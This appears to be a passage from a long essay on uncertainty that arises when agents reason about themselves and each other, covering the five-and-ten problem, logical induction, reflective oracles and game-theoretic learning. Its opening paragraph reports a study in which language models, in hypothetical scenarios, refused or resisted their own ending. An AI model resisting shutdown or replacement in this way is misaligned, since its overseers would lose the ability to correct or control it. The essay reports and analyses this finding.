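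All these choices were answers to hypothetical questions, and no model could copy or protect anything. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. They attributed the behaviour to the logic of each self-conception. But "this would end me" does not imply "I should refuse", and the added training did not teach that connection. The models probably learned it from human writing, where people usually resist their own end. If so, this would support part of Kulveit's argument. Hao and Ho did not test his further claim that later models absorb users' expectations.

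## Uncertainty that comes from reasoning about oneself

A model that knew exactly what its "I" referred to might still not know what it was about to do. Even without chance or outside disturbance, an agent can follow fixed rules, know those rules and everything else about its situation, and still be unable to learn its next choice before making it. Its uncertainty comes from its own reasoning, unlike that of the professor in the windowless room, who became uncertain because time passed.

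### Forecasts that an agent can defy

Consider a simple program that must go left or right. It looks up any forecast of its own choice and does the opposite. If it finds no forecast, it goes left.

1. Suppose the program can consult a forecast of its choice before it moves.
2. If the forecast is "left", the program goes right. If the forecast is "right", it goes left.
3. The forecast is false in both cases, so the program can never consult a correct one.

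The same argument applies if the program computes the forecast itself. A subroutine that always produced a correct forecast in time would supply what step 3 rules out, so the subroutine must sometimes be wrong, finish too late or give no answer.

The argument rules out only a correct forecast that reaches the agent. An outsider who has read the program and knows that its screen will show "left" can be certain that it will go right. That forecast stays correct as long as nobody puts it on the screen. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that don't want to defy forecasts. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a person who is slowly calculating which of two options is better. A friend who calculates faster announces which one the person will choose, and the person takes it without finishing the calculation.

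Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, no predictor could fully predict itself. Takács notes that Popper derived this from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof, and that Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay later discussed the argument in connection with free will. Takács concludes that an all-knowing predictor is impossible and that determinism contradicts itself. The second conclusion goes too far, because the contrary program is completely deterministic and the outsider predicts it perfectly. No predictor can always be right if its forecasts are always available to the agents it predicts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that a free agent may be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it, and even if it never chooses at random. The diagonal argument, as logicians call this kind of reasoning, supports that claim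 only when the agent can respond to the prediction.

Defying a forecast of one's own choice can be sensible. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payoff of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the certain payoff, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including its own choice. If it knows that it will take the certain payoff, the gamble is worth 1, so it should gamble. If it knows that it will gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it should take the certain payoff. In this problem, therefore, no deterministic agent can both know all the consequences of its beliefs and choose the option it knows to be better.

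### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can cause trouble even when nobody has designed the problem to be awkward. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent has its own source code and a description of the world, and it chooses by looking for proofs:

1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
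2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

The world pays the agent whichever amount it takes. If the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the 5, even though it seems that no proof of the kind described in line 2 could exist and the agent should reach line 3.

The explanation depends on two facts about logic. The first is that a statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if the agent doesn't take the 10, every statement that begins "if I take the 10" is true, however absurd its ending. The second is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

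1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, line 2 of the program makes the agent take the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent has not taken the 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent's own formal system can prove this by repeating steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

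The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would bring nothing. Everything it has proved is true, but this conclusion is true only because the agent takes the 5. More thinking can't correct the mistake, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The evidential rule divides by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the value of taking the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

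Demski and Garrabrant discuss several repairs. In one, the agent searches for proofs about what its options lead to, starting with the shortest, accepts any it finds and then takes the better option. This works in the simple world above, where the correct proof is very short. But if the world runs an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, a misleading proof may be shorter than the correct one.

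The agent could also allow for some uncertainty, such as a small chance of hardware failure. But if it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning can still apply within that 95%. The uncertainty can also distort how the agent compares its options. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left and never learns whether the right-hand path is better.

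A more effective repair is to make the agent occasionally take each option at unpredictable moments, so that it can learn from the results. One way is a rule that the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. But an agent that takes $5 instead of $10 once in every hundred choices loses five cents per choice on average. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson, because an act may have different consequences when nobody expects it. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard can either steal or be honest, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft. The applicant then learns that stealing is the better choice, although no interviewer would hire an applicant whose normal policy was to steal.

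People take the ten-dollar bill without any of these devices, even when they know in advance that they will. They may have odd ideas about what would have to be true for them to take the five ("I'd have to be blind"), but they still see that taking it would leave them with less money. Nobody has yet explained precisely how people separate the question of why they would take the five from the question of how much money they would have if they did.

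### Probabilities for one's own acts

Random exploration keeps the agent unsure of what it will do. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own options while deliberating. Levi excluded certainty because knowing one's choice ends deliberation, and an option the agent has ruled out is no longer an option. Their stronger claim, that intermediate probabilities are also impossible, relies partly on a link between probabilities and bets.

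On a common account, an agent's probability for an event is the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns one dollar if the event happens. But an agent that bets on its own act can make the event happen. Suppose Ann would pay one dollar to drink tea instead of coffee. Someone offers her a bet that costs two dollars and returns five if she drinks coffee. She should accept it and drink coffee, because the three dollars she gains outweigh the one dollar that tea is worth to her. If the bet costs 20 cents and returns 50, she should refuse it, because a gain of 30 cents doesn't make up for giving up tea. The odds are the same in both cases, so we can't infer from either answer a probability that she will drink coffee. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* by Rabinowicz sets out this argument and another, that such probabilities would be of no use in making the choice.

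Rabinowicz was not persuaded, and Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Joyce objected that Levi relied on a faulty model of how to measure belief. Even if Ann's bets fail to reveal her opinion about what she will drink, she may still have one. Joyce also thought that any plausible account of human agency needs such opinions. Alan Hájek answered the main arguments for Levi's thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggested several uses for probabilities about one's own choices. Katia Vavova's reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepted some of these criticisms but argued that Hájek had missed the most plausible version of the thesis and a real puzzle behind it. The puzzle is how people who are deciding what to do should use the good evidence they often have about what they are likely to do.

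Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes two meanings of "uncertain". A reader who is uncertain whether a book is a translation lacks knowledge, which Hansson calls *epistemic uncertainty*. A reader who is uncertain whether to read the book has not decided, which he calls *agentive uncertainty*. Uncertainty about the same question can be epistemic for one person and agentive for another, as when a student doesn't know what grade an essay will get and the teacher has not yet decided.

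People may also be unsure which kind of uncertainty they have. In one of Hansson's examples, someone plans to visit a gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a year's membership. Suppose membership costs 600 dollars and a single visit costs 10. If the plan is under the person's control, paying for each of about 104 visits would cost 1,040 dollars, so membership is cheaper. But most beginners don't keep to such plans, and someone who expects to go only 40 times should pay for each visit, which would cost 400 dollars. Buying the membership might also help the person keep going, so the forecast depends partly on the decision.

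People can treat their own future choices as something to predict or something to decide, and neither attitude is right in every case. A secret agent who is sure of never talking under torture should not rely on that resolution when deciding whether to accept a dangerous mission. Someone who has been drinking and says "I cannot control myself" may be using a prediction as an excuse. An adviser can predict another person's choice and still conclude that the person will do better by treating it as something to decide. For example, a doctor may tell a smoker that quitting is within the smoker's control because hearing this makes success more likely.

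The gym example involves choices the person will make later, whereas Levi's thesis is about the choice the agent is making now. A person can reasonably use evidence about their future weakness when deciding whether to buy a membership. It is less clear that evidence about whether they will buy the membership should help settle that decision.

### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Haim Gaifman proposed the acyclicity principle as a general rule for keeping such evidence out. Under this principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but may not depend essentially on the fact that the agent chooses one of them. Gaifman allowed an exception for signals to other people, since someone may meet a friend at the airport to show the friend that they chose to come.

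He compared the rule to the treatment of the liar paradox, the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. In his example, Adam can take one box containing 10 dollars or two boxes containing a total of 20 dollars. A completely trustworthy stranger promises him a bonus of 100 dollars if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, but if it earned the bonus it would be rational, and so it would not earn the bonus. Taking both boxes in the hope of the bonus fails in the same way. An onlooker can understand the promise and check afterwards whether Adam acted irrationally, but the promise gives Adam no reason he can act on. Under the principle, Adam ignores the promise and takes the 20 dollars.

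In another of Gaifman's examples, a forecast causes the same problem. Clive asks Eve for a loan. Eve values repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7 and losing the money at −16. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while Cassandra, an expert on people, gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will make the loan. Eve combines the two sets of probabilities, with weights that depend on Cassandra's record.

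| Weight on Cassandra | Combined probabilities | Expected utility of lending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.42 | −0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.38 | 0.36 |

Refusing the loan has a utility of 0. At a weight of 0.8, Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction false and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7, at which point Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse. Gaifman solves this by leaving the prediction about Eve out of her deliberation. The weight then stays at 0.8, and Eve refuses. She can update Cassandra's record after the decision.

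The principle implies Levi's and Spohn's conclusions, because an estimate of how likely one is to choose an option refers to the act of choosing. It also requires an agent that uses probabilities to treat its choice as independent of any event it judges the choice to have no bearing on. This seems to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Gaifman recommended taking one. He thought that after many trials in which people who took one box got rich, an agent could no longer honestly say that its choice had no bearing on the contents. The principle therefore doesn't settle what a choice has a bearing on, which is the hardest part of the problem. It would also reject the proof-reading agent's reason for taking the 5, but it doesn't show how to work out what the 10 would bring.

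### Logical uncertainty and a market in sentences

An agent may be unsure what it will choose only because it hasn't finished the calculation that determines its choice. This is logical uncertainty, which Savage's theory does not allow. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

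An agent that relaxes this law until it finds a proof still needs sensible probabilities in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to assign them by treating an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. The prices change daily, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

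The traders are computer programs that must produce their trading strategy for day n in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are calculated across every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent, by simple logical rules, with the theorems published so far. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit the market.

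Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would never have had more than five dollars at risk. Every share would be worth a dollar from then on, so the trader would keep gaining 50 cents a day. Because a logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited gains at limited risk, it cannot leave the price at 50 cents forever.

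*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why logical rules force a market to give sensible prices even to unprovable sentences. Without those rules, a market that paid out only when someone found a proof would merely estimate whether each sentence was provable. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. Under the rules, a trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents has spent five dollars on shares worth at least ten, even though neither sentence will ever be proved. The market has to price A and B so that traders can't make such profits.

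Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion, and that these prices reflect patterns before anyone has checked each case. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If φₙ is the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", its price on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, even if the program takes far longer than n days to run on input n. If the price kept falling clearly below a dollar, a trader could buy at those moments, wait for the proof and repeat this without limit.

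The same method handles self-defeating forecasts. For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents." Its shares are worth a dollar if the price is below 80 cents and nothing otherwise, so no price can match their value. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no fast trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. This works because traders' orders must change gradually as the price changes, so between a price at which they buy and one at which they sell, there is a price at which they do neither. The agent that sets these prices has no correct yes-or-no forecast to make, but it can hold a stable degree of doubt that fast traders cannot exploit.

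Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so replacing all its prices on day 23 with nonsense would not violate the criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. The algorithm also doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about, or what to do.

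### Learning to choose without knowing what would have happened

A logical inductor does not work as an agent if it simply chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to its prices. The reason is much the same as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took an option it does not take, and the market may never test its prices for that option. Random exploration would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want rationality to require randomness.

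Their alternative judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces a long series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It counts as a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
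- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. Over these tests, the hypothesis's total rewards must fall short of its promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let each one eventually bid again.

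In the five-and-ten problem, let the bills be worth 0.5 and 1. Suppose the agent keeps taking the 5 and expecting 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 0.9, for example, would offer more every time, so the agent would have to test it. Each test would pay 1, so the hypothesis would never fall short, and the agent would violate the second condition. The agent must therefore come to take the 10 almost every time. It doesn't need a theory of what would have happened if it had acted differently, because having to keep testing the hypothesis would correct any false belief about the 10.

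The agent also learns to take the guaranteed 1/2 in the problem that defeats the all-knowing agent. It can learn to prefer a guaranteed 0.6 to a bet on a remote binary digit of pi, if such digits are too hard to predict. In Newcomb's problem it learns to take one box, because it reliably gets more when it does. Causal decision theorists will object to this, as they do to the evidential rule.

These results don't show how an agent should make a single unfamiliar choice, since it may take the 5 many times before it learns. The theory also covers only agents that want the highest reward in the current round. If the agent's hypotheses include every one that a computer can evaluate within a given growth rate of running time, the agent's own running time must grow faster than that. Otherwise, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a higher reward.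 The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never run the test that the second condition requires.

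## Uncertainty that agents create for one another

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent keeps its hypotheses from predicting its choices by computing for longer than any of them, but two agents cannot each compute for longer than the other. If they try to predict each other by simulating each other's reasoning, each simulation contains a further simulation, and neither agent ever finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think.

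### Reid's argument from self-reference

Darryn Reid argued in 2018 that this kind of dependence makes uncertainty unavoidable. His argument concerns self-allocation, his term for an agent's decisions about how to commit itself and the resources it controls. It runs roughly as follows:

1. What an agent gains from its allocation depends on how other agents allocate themselves.
2. Each agent chooses its allocation in the light of the outcomes it expects.
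3. An expectation about outcomes is therefore partly an expectation about other expectations, including other agents' expectations about this one. Expectations refer to themselves.
4. Any system that allows self-reference contains questions that nobody inside it can answer.
5. Agents that allocate themselves therefore face uncertainty even if nothing disturbs them from outside.

Steps 1 to 3 describe traders and armies well, but not a gardener who eats what she grows. Step 4 is much harder to accept. Reid based it on Gödel's proof that consistent axioms for arithmetic leave some statements undecided, and on Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Both proofs use self-reference, but self-reference does not always lead to an unanswerable question. For example, the sentence "this sentence is provable" is provable by Löb's theorem.

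Turing's result also rules out only a general method for telling whether a program will stop. A programmer can often tell whether a particular program will. A trader who wants to know next week's price is asking one particular question, and Reid did not show that this question is unanswerable.

### Forecasts that come true

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether anyone can publish a correct forecast if people react to it. Suppose an agency forecasts the price of wheat, and farmers plant more when the forecast is higher, so that a published forecast of f leads to a price of 120 − f/2. A forecast of 100 leads to a price of 70, and a forecast of 60 leads to a price of 90. But a forecast of 80 leads to a price of 80, so the agency can publish a correct forecast by taking the farmers' reaction into account.

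Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Their result does not apply to the program that does the opposite of any forecast, because its behaviour jumps from one option to the other. Randomising can smooth out such jumps. John Nash proved in 1950 that if players may randomise, every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, two players who each toss a fair coin are in equilibrium, and each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities.

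Correct expectations can therefore exist in a system full of self-reference, but agents may still fail to reach them. There may be several equilibria and no way to choose between them. For example, a bank survives if all its depositors expect one another to leave their money in it, but they cause a run if they all expect one. An equilibrium may also be hard to compute. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as a broad class of fixed-point problems for which nobody had a fast general method. And agents who start with the wrong beliefs may be unable to learn the right ones.

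Gaifman's acyclicity principle doesn't remove these difficulties, because an agent that leaves its own choice out of its reasons still has to forecast other agents who are forecasting it.

### The El Farol bar

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur devised a simple case named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60.

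Suppose all 100 people trust the same attendance forecast. Everyone goes if it is below 60, and nobody goes if it is 60 or more, so no shared forecast is correct.

The game nevertheless has equilibria. If exactly 59 people go, they enjoy themselves, and none of the other 41 wants to become the sixtieth. Any group of 59 will do, so there are about 2 × 10²⁸ equilibria. Since the people are all alike, the problem gives no basis for choosing which 59 should go.

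There is also an equilibrium in which everyone goes with the same probability. Let a pleasant evening be worth 1, an unpleasant one −1 and staying at home 0. A person is indifferent between going and staying at home if there is an even chance that at most 58 of the other 99 will come. This happens when each of them goes with a probability of about 0.59. Average attendance is then about 59, and the bar is too crowded on a little under half of all evenings. If people reach this equilibrium, they can know the odds of any given attendance, though not how many will come tonight. The uncertainty that self-reference creates is then only what Knight called risk.

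Arthur doubted that people would reason their way there. In his computer simulation, each person had a handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate recently. Attendance soon averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating. If some people noticed a regular cycle, they destroyed it by acting on it. After Arthur assigned the rules and starting figures, nothing in the simulation was random.

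### Prices that never settle

William Brock and Cars Hommes found a similar effect in markets. In their 1997 model, producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. They can assume for free that the price will stay the same, or pay for a perfect forecast. After each period, producers move towards whichever method has recently earned more.

Suppose that supply rises by 1.35 for each unit by which producers expect the price to rise, and that demand falls by 0.5 for each unit by which the price does rise. Let x be the gap between the price and the level at which it could stay for ever, and let n be the share of producers who pay for the forecast. For supply to equal demand, the next gap must be

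x′ = −1.35(1 − n)x / (0.5 + 1.35n)

If almost nobody pays, each gap is about 2.6 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. A high price leads producers to supply too much, which lowers the next price too far. The exact forecast earns a producer 0.675 × (x′ − x)² more than the free rule does, before the cost of the forecast. Let this cost be 1, and let the share that pays next time be 1 / (1 + e^(−5g)), where g is the gain after the cost. Starting from a gap of 0.1 with 0.7% of producers paying, the market develops as follows:

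| Period | Gap from the steady price | Share that pays for the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 12% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.0004 | 0.7% |
| 13 | −0.84 | 40% |
| 14 | 0.66 | 93% |
| 15 | −0.04 | 3% |

The swings grow until nearly everyone buys the forecast, which brings the price back almost to its steady level. The forecast is then no longer worth its cost, so producers drop it and the swings start again. The next burst takes longer to build, has a smaller peak and ends further from the steady price. Brock and Hommes proved that if producers switch readily enough, such a market can become chaotic, so that a tiny difference in the starting price eventually leads to a completely different price history. In 1998 they found similar behaviour in a model of share prices, where traders switch between estimating what a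 share is worth and following recent trends.

This supports step 5 of Reid's argument without step 4. Prices are irregular although no shock hits the market, but the model contains no unanswerable question. Agents can even buy a correct forecast that accounts for everyone's reaction to it. The market is unstable because the forecast isn't worth buying in quiet times.

Reid thought that real markets fail in a similar way. In his account of the financial crisis of 2007–2008, firms relied on risk models that treated every danger as measurable. When investors realised this was wrong, they rushed to sell everything except the safest assets. Each sale made sense for the seller, but together they brought markets down. The models of Brock and Hommes show that a market can produce such instability by itself, but not how much of a particular crisis came from inside the market. Falling house prices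 and bad loans also played a part in 2007–2008.

### A government that the public can predict

Reid's main economic example of an unanswerable question comes from Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter, who published it in 1982. A policy-maker fully controls some part of the economy, such as the money supply. The public is good at predicting the policy-maker's actions, and the policy-maker's success depends on whether the public predicted the policy. In Reid's summary, different theories of rational choice then recommend different policies. The public needs a theory of the policy-maker's behaviour to forecast the policy, so it cannot form rational expectations either.

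The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* explains rational expectations as the assumption that people use all the important information they have and tend not to repeat their mistakes. *Optimal Monetary Policy* describes a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which, under this assumption, a government can raise output with extra money only if the increase surprises people. An increase they fully expect has no real effect.

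Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The government corresponds to the person choosing boxes, and the public corresponds to the predictor. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, sets out Broome's ranking of the outcomes. The numbers in brackets are illustrative utilities.

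| Government | Public expects more money | Public expects no change |
|---|---|---|
| Expands the money supply | inflation (1) | higher employment (3) |
| Leaves it alone | recession (0) | no change (2) |

Whatever the public expects, the government does better by 1 if it expands. Causal decision theory therefore recommends expanding. But if the public predicts correctly with probability r, the evidential rule gives these values:

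- Expand: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r
- Leave alone: r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r

Leaving the money supply alone is better if r is above 3/4. If the government follows the causal rule, the public expects inflation, and inflation occurs. The government would prefer to convince everyone that it will leave the money supply alone, but once they believed this, it would have a reason to surprise them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. A government that can bind itself in advance does better than one that is free to choose the best policy at every moment.

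This case doesn't involve a logical paradox. If the public knows that the government follows the causal rule, it correctly expects an expansion. If it knows that the government follows the evidential rule and believes the public predicts well, it correctly expects no change. The public is in doubt only if it doesn't know which rule the government follows. That doubt is real, since decision theorists disagree about the rules, but the public could reduce it by watching what the government does.

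Weber proposed to settle Newcomb's problem by treating it as a game between the agent and a predictor that wants to be right. The agent gives some probability p to the possibility that the predictor can see the choice and change the contents of the opaque box afterwards. If x is the amount that the predictor first put in the box, the expected payoffs in dollars are:

- Opaque box only: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × x
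- Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × x

The agent should take one box if p is at least 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. A predictor who knows p can work out which choice the agent will make and fill the box accordingly, so in equilibrium its prediction is always right, even without a record of past successes. The result also holds for agents who dislike risk, though with different thresholds, but it can fail for agents who like risk. If the agent's utility is the square of the money and p is between one in a million and about 0.2%, the predictor can be sure of being right only by making a threat that it would not want to carry out.

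Causal decision theorists can accept this, because Weber's agent takes one box only when its choice might affect the contents. In Newcomb's original problem the contents are already fixed, so p is 0 and Weber's agent takes both boxes. Weber has therefore solved a different but related problem, though perhaps one closer to real policy. In the policy case, p is the probability that the public can still change its wages and prices after seeing what the government does. With the utilities above, expanding the money supply gains 1 if the public cannot adjust and loses 1 if it can, so the government should leave the money supply alone if p is above 1/2. A government is more tempted to expand it unexpectedly when long contracts fix people's wages.

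### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

The public could learn about the government by watching it because the case assumed that one side could predict well. When each side is trying to learn about the other, learning can fail completely. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) describes two people, A and B, who play matching pennies once a day for prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

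Suppose for now that both care only about today's prize:

1. If A's forecast makes heads look even slightly better than tails, A plays heads for certain. The same goes for B.
2. If both play for certain, one of them loses, and would have played differently with a good forecast. So if both forecasts are good, at least one player must be randomising.
3. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected value.
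4. After ten days there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so B can have at most that many different forecasts for day eleven. For any one of them, B's tastes would have to satisfy an exact equation to make the two options equal.
5. If tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy one of these equations is zero.
6. It is therefore practically certain that at least one of the two makes a bad forecast, today and every other day.

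People who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may find cleverer ways to learn. Foster and Young proved that this doesn't save them. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game that is nearly zero-sum, so that what one wins the other loses. Each has finitely many options, and in every equilibrium of the zero-sum game both players use all their options with some probability.
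- Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Each player knows this but sees only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational. They always do what maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts, and they may care about the future to any degree short of valuing it equally with the present.
- They learn about each other only from the actions they see, but may use any learning rule.

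If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. The average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero, however long the game lasts. Play also fails to settle near a Nash equilibrium. *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning* calls this an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interactions.

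The theorem supports Reid's conclusion better than his own argument from Gödel does. It shows that rational agents can remain unable to predict one another forever because each keeps reacting to the other, even though the only random event takes place before the game begins. But the theorem concerns the odds on a known list of options, so it doesn't show that the agents face Keynesian uncertainty.

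Someone watching the two players may predict their play better than they can. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as in the past, and plays the best reply to that. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach those of the Nash equilibrium, although the players' forecasts may be badly wrong on any given day. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this convergence isn't guaranteed in other games.

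### Learning by testing hypotheses

Foster and Young got around their theorem in 2003 by giving up perfect rationality. *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (Norman, 2012) applied their method to an economy with a government and a public. Each agent holds a hypothesis about how the economy works and acts almost optimally given that hypothesis, but occasionally tries each of the other options. From time to time it collects data to test the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis fails, it picks a new one at random.

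Norman's example, taken from Thomas Sargent, shows why the occasional mistakes matter. Suppose unemployment is 5% when the public correctly expects the rate of inflation, and falls by one percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government wants to keep the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment low. It wrongly believes that unemployment will be 10% minus the rate of inflation, whether or not the public expects that inflation. It therefore chooses 5% inflation, for a total of 5² + 5² = 50. The public comes to expect 5%, so unemployment is 5%, as the government predicted. Zero inflation would give a total of 25 once the public expected it, but the government thinks it would push unemployment up to 10%.

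This false belief fits everything the government normally sees, so ordinary statistical learning can settle on it permanently. Under Norman's rule, the government will eventually try low inflation for long enough to find that unemployment does not rise to 10%. It then drops its hypothesis and may adopt the true one. A run of unusual data can also make it reject a true hypothesis, but this is rare if the tests use plenty of data. Norman proved that if the tests are good enough and accurate prediction matters to everyone, the agents spend almost all their time close to a rational-expectations equilibrium.

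Such agents never settle permanently, and because they pick new hypotheses at random, they may take a very long time to find a good one. Their list must also include a correct hypothesis for every way the others might behave. Norman notes that a richer list makes this more plausible but makes it harder to assume that the tests will distinguish between the hypotheses. The method would fail altogether in an economy that produces something nobody has thought of.

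### Reflective oracles

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational Bayesians can learn to predict one another if each starts with a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability for the strategy that the other actually uses. John Nachbar argued that this condition is very hard to meet. Suppose A and B each believe that the other chooses between two options every day by tossing a coin of unknown bias. Each then works out which option is better and plays it for certain. Neither is tossing a coin, so neither has considered the strategy that the other is using.

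The problem is therefore to find a set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supplied the main tool, the reflective oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues' agents also use. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs *left* greater than p?" The program may consult the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

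Consider again a program that always does the opposite of what is forecast. It queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to go left, and goes right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, the program goes left with probability 1 − y.

- If 1 − y is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then y = 1 and the program never goes left, which is a contradiction.
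- If 1 − y is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then y = 0 and the program always goes left, which is also a contradiction.
- If y = 1/2, the program goes left half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the third case is consistent, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The program cannot defy the forecast "50% left" because the oracle's random answer does not reliably show which side of 50% the probability is on. Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program has output probabilities that sum to 1.

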